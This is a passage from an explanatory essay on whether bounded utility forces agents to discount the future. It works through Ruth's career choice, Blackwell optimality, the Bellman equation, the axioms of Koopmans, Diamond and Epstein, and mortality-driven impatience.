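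1 − (gap between the long-run averages) / (sum of the spans of the biases),

where the span is the difference between the largest and smallest bias over all starting states, and one takes the inferior policy and starting state for which the fraction is smallest. When Ruth is certain to qualify, the gap is 0.4. Training has a one-off shortfall of 0.8 and the courier job has none, so the formula gives 1 − 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. With a 0.7 chance the gap is 0.1 and the shortfall is 0.5, which gives 0.8. In other problems the formula may overestimate how patient the agent has to be.

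### More patience can reverse a choice twice

In Ruth's problem a more patient agent is always more favourable to training, but this isn't true in general. Grand-Clément and Petrik describe a problem in which one action pays 1 immediately and nothing afterwards, while another pays 0, then 6, then −8, and then nothing. The second action has a discounted sum of 6γ − 8γ², which is more than 1 only when γ is between 1/4 and 1/2. At γ = 0.2 it is 0.88, at 0.4 it is 1.12, and at 0.6 it is 0.72. The very impatient agent takes the immediate payment because it gives the 6 too little weight, and the patient agent takes it because of the later loss. Someone who saw only the choice couldn't tell them apart. (There is also a third action, which ties with the first at γ = 3/4 and is otherwise never the best.)

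We can fit these rewards between 0 and 1 by adding 8 to every period's reward, including the zeros, and dividing by 14. This doesn't change anyone's choice, because all the histories go on forever. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that a problem with only two actions can have any even number of such reversals, at any discount factors we choose.

The reversals stop once γ is close enough to 1. In 1962 the statistician David Blackwell proved that in any problem with finitely many states and actions, some policy remains optimal for every γ above some point below 1. The worth of a policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the worths of two policies are either always equal or equal at only finitely many discount factors. Only finitely many policies assign one action to each state, so there is a largest discount factor at which any two policies change order, and above it the ranking stays fixed.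 When Ruth is certain to qualify, the last change is at γ = 0.5.

The discount factor at the last crossing can be much closer to 1. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) cites problems with n states in which 1/(1 − γ) is of the order of 2^(n/3) at the last crossing. For thirty states that is about a thousand, up to a constant factor, or a discount factor of roughly 0.999. The paper's own bounds depend on the number of states, the common denominator of the transition probabilities, and the size of the largest reward. The limit on rewards does not matter in itself. The paper assumes that all rewards are integers, which is possible for any rational rewards after rescaling, and a larger maximum allows two integer rewards to differ by a smaller fraction of the range. Ruth's utilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 1 become 3, 1 and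 5, so the best two states differ by 40% of the maximum, whereas 0.99, 0.2 and 1 become 99, 20 and 100, so the best two differ by only 1%.

### The best successor state

Myopic and far-sighted agents both choose the action with the best successor state, but a myopic agent ranks the states by utility, while a far-sighted agent ranks them by value.

The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, defines these values:

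v(s) = u(s) + γ · maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

Here u(s) is the utility of state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to the successor state s′. The sum is the expected value of what comes next if the agent takes action a, and the maximum selects the action with the highest expected value. Values appear on both sides of the equation, so the values of all the states must be consistent with one another.

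This example uses γ = 0.9 and again assumes that Ruth is certain to qualify. As a courier she stays in the same state, so the value of that job satisfies v = 0.6 + 0.9v, which gives v = 6. The same calculation gives the instructor's job a value of 10. The training year has a value of 0.2 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.2. Of the two successor states, the training year therefore has the higher value (9.2 against 6), even though it has the lower utility (0.2 against 0.6).

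The maximum in the equation matters when she has choices later. Suppose her chance of qualifying is 0.6. If failure leaves her at 0 forever, the training year has a value of 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6 × 10 = 5.6, less than the courier's 6. Now let her become a courier a year after failing. The value of the failed state rises from 0 to 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, and that of the training year to

0.2 + 0.9 × (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5.4) ≈ 7.54.

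Training is now the better choice, although the utility of every state is the same as before.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) models an artificial agent using a utility function with values between 0 and 1, a model of its environment and a separate discount factor, γ. The agent chooses by value, using a version of the Bellman equation in which utility depends on the history so far. Hibbard bounds utility so that the sum of future utilities converges, which also requires γ to be below 1 if there is no last period. The bound still allows γ to be anything from nearly 0 to nearly 1. Hibbard adds that the value function can be regarded as another utility function. That is correct, but it makes "the state with the highest utility" ambiguous, because an agent that maximises the value function one step at a time is planning for the long run by the original utility function.

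The rankings by utility and by value agree in some cases. Write C(s) for the expected value of what follows state s under the best action, so that v(s) = u(s) + γC(s). If state s has a higher utility than state t, it also has a higher value whenever

u(s) − u(t) > γ · (C(t) − C(s)).

The rankings agree if γ is 0 or if s leads to a future at least as good as t does. For example, if Ruth's choice of sandwich at lunch has no effect on her afternoon, she can take the one she likes best. The rankings also agree if the utilities already include the future, as when a chess player's utility for a position is the probability of winning from it and only the final result has value.

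A bound affects this inequality by limiting how much later rewards can matter. If all utilities lie between 0 and 1, two futures can differ in value by at most 1/(1 − γ). Ruth's courier job has a utility 0.4 higher than the training year, so she should become a courier whatever follows either choice if γ/(1 − γ) is less than 0.4, which is true for any γ below about 0.286. Without a bound, no positive discount factor could guarantee this, because a large enough later reward would always outweigh the 0.4. So a bound guarantees a myopic choice in such a case if the agent is also impatient enough, but the bound doesn't make the agent impatient.

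When actions lead to lotteries, utility and value rank every lottery the same way only if the values are a positive affine transformation of the utilities. Putting the states in the same order isn't enough, for the same reason as in the umbrella example.

### Why boundedness cannot settle the matter in a finite problem

Any utility function on finitely many states or histories is bounded, because it has a largest and a smallest value.

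In a finite problem, every utility function is bounded, so we can't infer an agent's horizon from the fact that its utility function is bounded. If a bound made agents myopic, every agent in every finite problem would be myopic, including the Ruth who trains as an instructor. If a bound made agents plan for the long run, the Ruth who ranks jobs by the coming year alone would have to train too. But both Ruths are possible, and they have the same utilities for the same states.

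Hibbard argues that we should define artificial agents using only finite sets, because the universe is finite and infinite sets cause mathematical problems for no benefit. If that is right, every real agent has a bounded utility function, so boundedness would be an odd explanation for why some agents are patient and others are impatient.

Infinite problems need separate treatment because a bound on utility is then a real restriction, as it was for utility functions of Ruth's wealth, and because results that hold for finite problems can fail. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that for any finite collection of problems that each end after a fixed number of steps, a single discount factor below 1 is close enough to 1 for all of them. It only has to exceed the highest of the individual thresholds. An infinite collection may have no highest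 threshold. Suppose the courier job has a utility of 0.9 in the first version of Ruth's choice, 0.99 in the second, 0.999 in the third, and so on, with everything else unchanged and Ruth certain to qualify. The thresholds are then 0.875, 0.9875, 0.99875, and so on. Training has the higher long-run average in every version, but for any discount factor γ below 1, a discounting Ruth turns it down in some version, even though all the utilities lie between 0 and 1.

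Problems with finitely many states can also go on forever. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* gives the example of a legged robot's stabilisation module, which can't stop once the robot is stable because the robot might still fall over (*Planning Horizon*). Without discounting, a yearly utility of 0.6 and a yearly utility of 1 both add up to infinity. The Bellman equation for the courier job becomes v = 0.6 + v, which no finite number satisfies. When γ is below 1, we can start from any guess at the values and apply the equation repeatedly, and each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. At γ = 0.9, an error of 1 is down to at most 0.35 after ten rounds. At γ = 1, the errors may not shrink. Bounding each year's utility doesn't solve this problem. A bound on the utility of the whole endless history is a much stronger assumption, which some economists have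 used to derive discounting from axioms.

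## Does a bound on utility force an agent to discount the future?

A bound on the utility of whole histories forces an agent to discount the future only if several other conditions hold, mainly that its ranking of possible futures never depends on the past or the date. Even then, the discount factor can be any number between 0 and 1.

Economists came to the question because an endless sum of bounded rewards can be infinite. Without discounting, the rewards from each of Ruth's careers add up to infinity, so the sum can't rank the careers. The sum also can't be a bounded utility function over histories, so an agent with such a function must combine the years in some other way.

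### Koopmans's postulates

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, looked for conditions on an agent's preferences that would imply impatience, without assuming a sum or a discount factor. The outcomes are endless streams of consumption, with one level for each period. A stream is a history in which only consumption matters. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* puts his five postulates roughly as follows:

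- Continuity: a slight change in a stream changes its utility only slightly.
- Sensitivity: some change in the first period alone makes a difference to utility.
- Non-complementarity: the ranking of first periods does not depend on what follows them, and the ranking of futures does not depend on the first period.
- Stationarity: two futures keep their order when both are put off by one period behind the same first period.
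- Boundedness: there is a best stream and a worst stream.

From these, Koopmans proved impatience for certain broad classes of streams, though not for all of them.

HET Website gives an informal reason why impatience should follow, but it relies on comparing the sizes of utility differences. Suppose stream A is better than stream B in every period, and we put the same extra period in front of both. The new streams agree in their first period, so they should differ less than A and B did. If a difference matters less when it comes a period later, an agent should want the better results early. But Koopmans's utility is ordinal, meaning that only the order of the numbers matters. We can stretch or squeeze the gaps between them without changing the ranking of any two streams, so "differ less" has no meaning unless something else fixes the size of the gaps.

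A version that Koopmans published in 1972 gives the familiar discounted sum. Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, sets it out for streams whose consumption levels stay between some two limits. Instead of a best and a worst stream, the postulates require that a stream with at least as much in every period is at least as good overall. The agent must then rank streams by

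(1 − γ) · (u(x₁) + γu(x₂) + γ²u(x₃) + …),

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the consumption levels and γ lies strictly between 0 and 1. Lauwers, citing Koopmans, treats the independence between periods as a convenience for the investigation and not as a realistic assumption.

### Diamond and the equal treatment of periods

In *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* (1965), the economist Peter Diamond asked whether an agent could treat all periods alike. He worked out what several sets of axioms imply about impatience, using two definitions of closeness between streams. In the sup topology, the distance between two streams is the largest difference in any single period. In the product topology, two streams are close if they nearly agree over a long initial stretch, whatever happens afterwards. A thousand years at 0 followed by 1 forever is close to 0 forever in the product topology, but as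 far from it as possible in the sup topology.

Diamond let the reward in each period be any number from 0 to 1. Lauwers reports his main theorem, which Diamond credited to Yaari. No complete and transitive ranking of these streams can satisfy all three of the following conditions:

- it is continuous in the sup topology,
- raising the reward in one period and lowering none always makes a stream better, and
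- swapping the rewards of two periods makes no difference.

The proof for the product topology is short. It uses streams with a reward of 1 in a single period n and 0 in all others. By the third condition, all such streams are equally good. But as n grows, they converge to the stream with no rewards. By continuity, a reward of 1 in the first period is then no better than no reward, which contradicts the second condition.

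So a continuous and complete ranking can't treat periods equally, even when rewards are bounded between 0 and 1. But an agent can treat periods unequally without being impatient. It could give the first period a weight of 1/4, the second 1/2, the third 1/8, the fourth 1/16 and so on. This agent meets the first two conditions, yet it would rather have the better of two results in the second period than in the first. To exclude it, we need stationarity.

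### Adding lotteries

Epstein (1983), in *Stationary Cardinal Utility and Optimal Growth under Uncertainty*, extended Koopmans's approach to lotteries over streams. Consumption in each period lies between 0 and some maximum L, and the agent's preferences have four properties:

1. At least one stream is better than another.
2. There is a consumption level that we can put in front of any two lotteries without changing their order.
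3. The ranking of lotteries over later consumption does not depend on consumption in the first period.
4. The agent has a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function U over streams, and U is continuous in the product topology.

The second property is stationarity, and the third is what Epstein calls "risk independence" of the future from the past. Risk independence requires that if Ruth would rather gamble on qualifying as an instructor than be a courier for certain, she has the same preference after a good year as after a bad one. Together, stationarity and risk independence let us put any consumption level c in front of two lotteries without reversing the preference between them.

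Write (c, y) for the stream that starts with c and continues with y. By the same reasoning as for memorylessness, U(c, y) must be a stretched and shifted copy of U(y):

U(c, y) = v(c) + B(c) · U(y), with B(c) > 0.

Here v(c) is the amount credited to the first period, and B(c) is the weight on everything after it. Putting c in front shrinks or stretches every difference in utility between futures by a factor of B(c), which gives a meaning to HET Website's comparison of gaps.

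### From a bound to a discount factor

Suppose U reaches a highest value M on some best stream and a lowest value m on some worst stream. If we put the same consumption level c in front of both, the difference between their utilities changes from M − m to B(c) · (M − m). But no two streams can differ by more than M − m, so B(c) can't exceed 1.

If B(c) is 1, putting c in front of any stream adds v(c) to its utility. If v(c) were positive, putting c in front of the best stream would raise its utility above M, and if v(c) were negative, putting c in front of the worst stream would lower its utility below m. So v(c) must be 0, which means that U(c, y) = U(y) for every y and a period with consumption c makes no difference to utility. The same argument works if U approaches its limits without reaching them.

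If U is bounded, therefore, then for each consumption level, either a period at that level reduces the weight of everything after it, or the agent doesn't care whether the period happens. This rules out an undiscounted sum, in which a period can matter without reducing the weight of later periods.

A bound on utility forces an agent to discount the future only if it applies to whole streams, not just to single periods. In an example from *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice* (Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker, 2008), daily utility is bounded but each day counts twice as much as the day before. A day with cake has a utility of 1 and a day with bread 0. The example includes only streams that become constant at some point, and a constant stream with daily utility u has the value u/(1 − 2), or −u. Cake for one day and then bread forever is worth 1, cake for ten days and then bread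 is worth 1,023, and the value grows without limit as the number of cake days increases. Yet cake forever is worth −1, less than bread forever, which is worth 0. These preferences are bizarre, but they satisfy stationarity and independence between periods.

### How the neutral case drops out

Epstein uses continuity to rule out B(c) = 1. Suppose adding a year at consumption level c before any stream leaves it exactly as good. Then any number of such years followed by stream y is exactly as good as y. As the number of years grows, these streams converge in the product topology to consuming c forever. By continuity, y is then exactly as good as consuming c forever, and since y could be any stream, all streams are equally good. That contradicts the first assumption, so B(c) must be below 1.

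This step depends on what "close" means. In the product topology, differences between two streams that occur late enough can hardly affect how close the streams are, and Epstein says that this topology imposes the insignificance of the distant future. His main theorem therefore assumes part of what it proves. The bound on U also comes from this assumption, because when consumption is limited to between 0 and L, any utility function that is continuous in the product topology has a maximum and a minimum.

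Epstein answers this worry in an appendix, where he replaces the product topology with the sup topology. He then has to assume that U is bounded, and he strengthens the first assumption so that for every consumption level c, there is some stream y for which (c, y) and y are not equally good. This directly excludes a period that makes no difference, and B(c) is again below 1. I find this version more informative about the bound because it keeps the bound separate from any assumption about the distant future. The bound excludes factors above 1, and the strengthened assumption excludes a factor of exactly 1.

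The agent whose utility for total winnings of $x is 1 − e^(−x/500) does not satisfy this stronger assumption. Its utility is bounded, but a period in which it wins nothing has v = 0 and B = 1, so it is equally happy to win $400 now or after a million such periods.

### What Epstein's formula says about impatience

If we apply the equation for U(c, y) again and again, the utility of a whole stream becomes

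U(c₀, c₁, c₂, …) = v(c₀) + B(c₀)v(c₁) + B(c₀)B(c₁)v(c₂) + ….

Epstein writes B(c) as e^(−u(c)), with u(c) positive, so that the product of the factors becomes the exponential of a sum. Here u measures how heavily the agent discounts after a period, not the utility of that period.

Impatience now holds for all streams. Suppose c forever is better than c′ forever. Having c first and c′ second, instead of the other way round, raises the utility of any stream that starts with these two periods by

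(1 − B(c)) · (1 − B(c′)) · (U(c forever) − U(c′ forever)).

All three factors are positive, so the better level should come first whatever follows. For example, with rewards of 1 and 0.6 and a constant discount factor of 0.9, the gain from putting the better level first is 0.1 × 0.1 × (10 − 6) = 0.04.

Impatience also affects choices between lotteries. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether Ruth has an instructor's career or a courier's, and she prefers the instructor's. One of the two careers must start a year late, and the year of waiting would be the same for either. Before the toss, she would rather delay the courier's career, because a delay shrinks the difference between a career and any alternative to it, and she has more to lose if the better career is delayed.

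Epstein calls his result an "intriguing demonstration" of the common view that uncertainty contributes to discounting. That description could be misleading, because his agent is impatient even between two certain streams, so the reason can't be that the agent might die before getting the later reward. The lotteries matter because the agent's choices among them fix the size of the gaps between utilities, and a bound can then limit how much those gaps grow.

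### How little this settles

The theorem excludes only discount factors of 1 or more. Factors of 0.5 and 0.999999 both satisfy all four of Epstein's assumptions. Ruth trains as an instructor if her factor is above 0.5 and becomes a courier if it is below, so we can't tell from the theorem which job she will take.

Lauwers makes the same point about Koopmans's postulates, which allow annual discount factors of both 0.9862 and 0.9737. In figures Lauwers takes from Fleurbaey and Zuber, a dollar invested today must return at least $16.13 in 200 years to be better than a dollar consumed now if the factor is 0.9862, and at least $206.11 if it is 0.9737.

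The factor needn't even be constant. To get a constant γ, Epstein adds a fifth assumption, that preferences over lotteries in the first two periods don't depend on consumption in later ones. He regards a factor that varies with consumption as an appealing generalisation, and gives an example in which

B(c) = 2.25 / (√c + 1)²

for consumption of at least 0.36, which is the subsistence level, and v(c) is always −1. This factor is about 0.88 at subsistence, 0.56 when consumption is 1, and 0.25 when it is 4. If consumption never falls below 0.36, the utility of every stream lies between about −8.3 and −1. One bounded utility function can therefore make the same agent fairly patient when it is poor and very impatient when it is rich.

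### What the bound adds once the discount factor is given

If we already know γ, a bound on each period's reward tells us how far ahead an agent ever needs to look. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99. After n periods, one plan is ahead of another by 1 in discounted total. The other plan catches up fastest if it earns 1 in every later period while the leader earns 0. It then gains

0.99ⁿ + 0.99ⁿ⁺¹ + … = 100 × 0.99ⁿ.

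This is 1.002 when n is 458 and 0.992 when n is 459, so nothing that happens after period 459 can overturn the lead. A smaller lead takes longer to become safe. For example, a lead of 0.01 is safe only after period 917.

| Discount factor | Largest possible total | Period after which a lead of 1 is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 6,905 |
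| 0.999999 | 1,000,000 | about 13.8 million |

If a period is a day, the cut-off comes after fifteen months at γ = 0.99 and after nearly 38,000 years in the last row. All five agents have the same bound on their rewards, so their cut-offs differ only because of γ.

If rewards are unbounded, discounting alone doesn't produce a cut-off. At γ = 0.99, a reward of about 100 in period 459 adds 1 to the discounted total, and so does a reward of about 10,000 in period 918. Beals and Koopmans (1967), in *Maximizing Stationary Utility in a Constant Technology*, describe a sequence of streams of this kind. Each stream has consumption in only one period. That period comes later in each successive stream, and the amount consumed grows just fast enough to keep the discounted value at 1. An agent that discounts heavily might still plan for the distant future if rewards there can be large enough.

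The cut-off returns if rewards can grow, but discounting shrinks them faster. Suppose consumption is at most 1 in the first period and the maximum rises by 2% each period. If the reward is the square root of consumption, the largest possible discounted reward changes each period by a factor of 0.99 × √1.02, or about 0.99985. Because this is below 1, a lead of 1 becomes safe after roughly 59,000 periods. If the reward is consumption itself, the factor is 0.99 × 1.02 = 1.0098, and no lead is safe. Bleichrodt and colleagues derive the general condition for this family of examples, which is that discounting must outweigh growth in utility, not growth in consumption.

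### Discounting without a bound

Koopmans speculated about dropping his postulate that there is a best and a worst stream. Bleichrodt and colleagues show that his remaining conditions still imply bounded utility, which he had not foreseen.

Suppose consumption can be any amount from 0 upwards, more is always better, and the agent ranks all consumption streams by a utility function whose values fill an interval. Suppose also that it ranks streams with a finite discounted sum by that sum. The agent must then prefer any stream with an infinite sum to every stream with a finite sum. The utilities of streams with finite sums therefore fill the lower part of the interval, and the utilities of streams with infinite sums fill the upper part.

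No stream is the best of those with finite sums, because a little more consumption in the first period always improves a stream and leaves its sum finite. No stream is the worst of those with infinite sums, because a little less consumption in one period makes a stream worse and leaves its sum infinite. But if we cut an interval in two, the point at the cut must be either the top of the lower part or the bottom of the upper part. So one of the two groups must be empty. Constant streams have finite sums, so no stream can have an infinite sum. But if the utility of a single period had no upper limit, we could construct a stream with an infinite sum by letting utility grow faster than the discount factor shrinks it. Hence the utility of a single period must be bounded.

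The problem arises because Koopmans's agent has to rank every conceivable stream. Bleichrodt and colleagues let the agent rank a smaller set, which must include the streams that eventually become constant. They replace the bound with a condition called tail robustness. If a stream is better than receiving some amount β forever, it must still be better when we replace everything after period T with β, for every large enough T. The same must hold for "worse". They also require every stream in the set to be exactly as good as some constant stream.

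With stationarity, sensitivity to the first period, independence between the first two periods and some ordinary technical conditions, this is equivalent to ranking streams by a discounted sum with a constant factor between 0 and 1. The utility of a period can be any continuous function that isn't constant, bounded or not. Tail robustness excludes factors above 1, such as the one in the cake and bread example, and sensitivity to the first period excludes a factor of exactly 1, as it did in Epstein's appendix. So an agent can have good reason to discount even if its utility is unbounded.

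Tail robustness is an assumption about the distant future. An agent that cares about something no finite number of periods can settle will violate it, just as it violates Pitis's horizon continuity. Stating it separately lets anyone who rejects discounting see which assumption to question.

### Agents that don't discount, or not at a constant rate

An agent that ranks streams by their long-run average has a bounded utility function and doesn't discount. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does their average. If the running average doesn't converge, we can use the lowest level to which it keeps returning. Adding a year to the start of a stream doesn't change its long-run average, so B(c) = 1 and v(c) = 0 for every c, which is the case that Epstein had to exclude. The agent's preferences are stationary and don't depend on the past. The agent is therefore a counterexample to the claim that a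 bound forces discounting. But it is indifferent to a bad year, or even a bad century, which most people would regard as a good reason to require sensitivity to each period.

Overtaking criteria take single years into account without discounting. One stream is at least as good as another if, from some period on, its running total is never lower. When Ruth is certain to qualify, training has the higher total from the third year on, so she trains. If she has only a 0.6 chance of qualifying and gets 0 forever if she fails, her expected total after n years is 0.6n − 0.4 with training and 0.6n as a courier. She therefore becomes a courier, even though the two options are equally good by the long-run average.

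Overtaking can't compare some pairs of streams. Suppose one stream pays 0.5, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and another pays 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. The first is ahead by 0.5 after every odd period and behind by 0.5 after every even one, so neither overtakes the other permanently. An agent that uses this criterion violates completeness, so no utility function, bounded or unbounded, can represent its preferences over all streams.

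We can't easily repair this by adding the missing comparisons. Lauwers reports that complete rankings exist that respond to every improvement and aren't affected by swapping two periods. But Lauwers and Zame have shown that no one can construct such a ranking explicitly, so it would be of little help to Ruth. The proof that one exists relies on the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that can prove something exists without showing how to find it.

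An agent can also give up stationarity and let its discounting change with age, an idea that Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter studied in 2011. Suppose Ruth gives year t a weight of 1/(t(t + 1)), so the first year has a weight of 1/2, the second 1/6 and the third 1/12. The weights add up to 1, so her utility is bounded. The next year counts a third as much as the current one when she is in year 1, 83% as much in year 10 and 98% as much in year 100. If she chooses between the two jobs in year 1, she is indifferent, because that year weighs as much as all later years together. If she chooses in year 2, she trains, because the later years together weigh twice as much as the current one.

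Ruth becomes more patient as she gets older, but she doesn't change her plans, because the relative weights of any two future years stay the same. If she reset the weights each year so that the current year had a weight of 1/2, her plans could change from year to year.

Age-dependent discounting doesn't require a constant factor, but it still discounts the future. Suppose utility is a weighted sum of rewards, and each reward can be anything from 0 to 1 regardless of the others. The sum has an upper bound only if the weights add up to a finite number, so all the periods after some distant date must together have almost no weight. The weights may rise from one period to the next, as they did for the agent that preferred its rewards in the second period, but they can't stay above any fixed positive level forever.

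The argument for B(c) ≤ 1 assumed that c can come before both the best and the worst stream. That isn't true if some steps lead only to a narrow range of futures. Suppose all the futures that can follow a step have utilities between 0.4 and 0.6. The step could triple the differences between those utilities and still keep them all between 0 and 1. With B = 3 and v = −1, for example, they would range from 0.2 to 0.8. This is how Pitis can allow a factor above 1 for a time, and why he objected to preferences over impossible histories.

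### Should the present decide?

Much of this literature concerns a planner choosing for many generations rather than an agent choosing for itself. The discount factor then determines how much later people's welfare counts, and several economists object on ethical grounds to any factor below 1.

Chichilnisky (2013), in *Sustainable Development*, proposes as axioms that neither the present nor the future should have a dictatorial role in society's choices. Under Lauwers's definition, a ranking makes the present a dictator if, whenever it puts one stream above another, there is a period after which we can change both streams in any way without changing their order. Discounted sums of bounded rewards have this property, and the cut-off at period 459 is an example.

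Lauwers illustrates the objection with a forest. If every generation cuts at a sustainable rate, each gets a utility of 0.25, forever. Or n generations can hold back and get 0.1 each, after which the next n cut as much as they can and get 1 each. This destroys the forest, and all later generations get 0. With γ = 0.99, the best n is 79, and the normalised discounted sum is about 0.3025, which is more than 0.25, so the planner destroys the forest after 158 generations. A more patient planner with γ = 0.999 chooses n = 798. The sum is again about 0.3025, and the forest is still destroyed, after 1,596 generations.

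Koopmans had some sympathy with the objection. In a paper for the Pontifical Academy of Sciences' *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, he started from the view that an extra unit of consumption is equally welcome in any future decade. But he pointed out that no utility function over all infinite consumption paths could be neutral in this way and also satisfy his other postulates. In his Nobel lecture, as Lauwers recounts, he defended discounting as "perhaps a pity, but not a sin" where it denies distant generations permanently higher consumption that would have required a substantial sacrifice now.

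The economist Kenneth Arrow argued that equal treatment also has unacceptable consequences. If an investment by the first generation brings a small benefit to every later one, the undiscounted gain is infinite, and the planner should demand almost any sacrifice from the first generation. Lauwers replies that Arrow's argument assumes later generations will be at least as well off as earlier ones. In the forest example, later generations have nothing, and Arrow's argument doesn't justify leaving them in that position.

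Chichilnisky's proposal adds to the discounted sum a second term that depends only on how a stream behaves in the long run. In a simple case, a planner's utility is half the normalised discounted sum plus half the long-run average. With γ = 0.99, cutting down the forest is worth about 0.15 and preserving it 0.25, so the planner preserves it. This utility function is bounded between 0 and 1 but always gives half its weight to the distant future.

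But such a planner violates stationarity. Suppose γ = 0.9. A reward of 1 in the first year and nothing afterwards is worth 0.05, while nothing for fifty years and then 0.095 a year forever is worth 0.0477, so the planner prefers the first stream. Delaying both streams by one empty year lowers the value of the first to 0.045 but leaves the second at about 0.0477, so the planner now prefers the second.

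## What changes when the bound applies to the lifetime total?

An agent that applies a bounded increasing function to its lifetime total, the undiscounted sum of its rewards, isn't impatient if it knows how long it will live. A risk of early death can make it impatient, by an amount that depends on how sharply the function flattens over the rewards still to come.

### Capping each period and capping the total

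When Ruth chose between two jobs, each year's reward lay between 0 and 1. That cap limits what one year can contribute, but forty good years still count forty times as much as one. An agent can instead add up the rewards and then apply a bounded function g to the total. With g(x) = 1 − e^(−x), a total of 1 has a utility of 0.632, a total of 2 has 0.865, and a total of 10 has 0.99995. All reward beyond 10 adds less than 0.00005 to the utility combined.

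When outcomes are certain, Ruth's whole career still counts, because g is increasing and so ranks histories in the same order as their totals. If she works for forty years, her total is 24 as a courier and 39.2 if she trains as an instructor. Both utilities are within a ten-billionth of 1, but the second is higher, so she trains.

The order of the rewards doesn't matter either, since 0.2 followed by 1 has the same total as 1 followed by 0.2. The economist Bommier (2007), in *Mortality, Time Preference and Life-Cycle Models*, calls such preferences "time neutral". A little extra reward in any year raises utility in proportion to the slope of g at the lifetime total. That slope is the same for every year, so it cancels out when we compare two years. (The total has to be finite. If both jobs last forever, both histories have a utility of 1 and Ruth is indifferent.)

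The function g does change her attitude to risk. Suppose a coin toss decides whether she has a good year and then a bad one or the reverse, with rewards of 1 and 0. Her total is 1 either way, so her utility is 0.632. If the toss instead decides whether both years are good or both are bad, her expected utility is only 0.432. Bommier calls a preference for the first toss temporal risk aversion. An agent that maximises a sum of rewards, discounted or not, is indifferent between the two tosses.

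Temporal risk aversion matters for any risk with lasting consequences, such as a bad investment that lowers consumption for years or, at the extreme, death. *Risk aversion and planning horizons* (Bommier and Rochet, 2006) also drops the assumption that utility is a sum over periods.

### Why a risk of death produces impatience

Economists usually handle uncertain survival by multiplying the utility of each future year by the probability of living to see it. Bommier (2006), in *Uncertain Lifetime and Intertemporal Choice*, points out that this assumes risk neutrality about the length of life. If every year brings the same reward and there is no other discounting, someone who values the future this way is indifferent between forty more years for certain and an even chance of twenty or sixty. Someone who maximises the expected value of 1 − e^(−x), where x is the total reward over their lifetime,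 prefers the certain forty years.

This preference leads to impatience. An agent that can't avoid the risk of dying young can take its rewards early, so that its life won't be both short and poor in rewards.

Suppose an agent is sure to live through the first period and has a 0.9 chance of living through a second and last one. Its rewards are x₁ and x₂, so its expected utility is

0.1 · g(x₁) + 0.9 · g(x₁ + x₂).

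A little more reward in the first period raises both terms, and a little more in the second raises only the last one. Writing g′ for the slope of g, the weight of a small second-period gain relative to the same gain in the first period is

0.9 · g′(x₁ + x₂) / [0.1 · g′(x₁) + 0.9 · g′(x₁ + x₂)].

If g is linear, all the slopes are equal and the weight is 0.9, the chance of survival. If g(x) = 1 − e^(−x), the slope at x is e^(−x), and the weight becomes 0.9e^(−x₂) / (0.1 + 0.9e^(−x₂)).

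| Reward in each period | Weight if g is linear | Weight if g(x) = 1 − e^(−x) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.31 |

The agent has the same chance of survival in both rows, but in the second row it loses more if it dies early, so it puts more weight on the period it is sure to have.

A longer possible future has the same effect. If each period yields 1 and the agent may survive to a third period, again with probability 0.9, the second period's weight relative to the first falls from 0.77 to 0.59. If the number of possible periods is unlimited, it falls to 0.9e^(−1), or 0.33, and each later period has 0.33 times the weight of the one before. This is ordinary exponential discounting, although the agent has no preference about time as such. *Uncertain Lifetime and Intertemporal Choice* reports that exponential discounting results approximately from constant risk aversion about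 length of life, and hyperbolic discounting from hyperbolic risk aversion.

The effect can change Ruth's career. Suppose she is sure to live through the first year and survives each year to the next with probability 0.9. If she maximises her expected total, the risk of death works like a discount factor of 0.9, so she trains, as before. If she applies 1 − e^(−x) to the total, courier work has an expected utility of 0.89 and training 0.88, so she becomes a courier. But if she applies 1 − e^(−x/10), which has the same lower and upper bounds, the expected utilities are 0.38 for courier work and 0.47 for training, so she trains. Her choice depends on how much of the curve her lifetime rewards cover.

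An unbounded function can also produce this impatience. With g(x) = ln(1 + x) and a reward of 1 in each of two periods, the second period has a weight of 0.86. A bounded function can also make an agent more patient than its chance of survival suggests. One example is the function g(x) that equals (x/10)² up to a total of 10 and 1 from there on. With the same rewards, the second period has a weight of 0.95, because this function gets steeper until it reaches its maximum. Bommier proves in the 2007 paper that, when no reward is negative, a more concave function (one that bends downwards more sharply) always makes the agent discount more heavily. A bounded function that keeps increasing must flatten eventually, but an agent's possible totals may all lie on an earlier part of the curve.

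### Telling this apart from ordinary discounting

We can't identify the source of someone's impatience by watching them save. Bommier shows that, for any fixed pattern of mortality, functions of the lifetime total can reproduce, as closely as we like, the choices of any agent that discounts a sum of rewards at a non-negative rate. The two theories predict different choices when mortality changes.

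In the standard theory, the discount rate at a given age is the death rate at that age plus a fixed preference for the present. If a concave function applies to total lifetime utility, a higher death rate at age 60 still raises the discount rate at 60, but it lowers the rate at every earlier age, because someone who dies at 30 then loses less. Longer lives can therefore make young people either more or less patient.

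Bommier considers a 30-year-old American who discounts at 4% a year under 1937 mortality, and calculates how the discount rate changes under 1960 mortality. It falls by only 0.25 percentage points under the standard theory, compared with 1.74 points under an exponential function of the lifetime total and 1.93 under a power function. After 1960, the death rate at 30 changed little while life expectancy kept rising, and the discount rate rises slightly under the exponential function. A similar calculation covers someone who earns $20,000 a year until 60. Moving from 1950 to 2000 mortality raises this person's wealth at retirement by 14% under the standard theory and by 26% or 28% under the other two.

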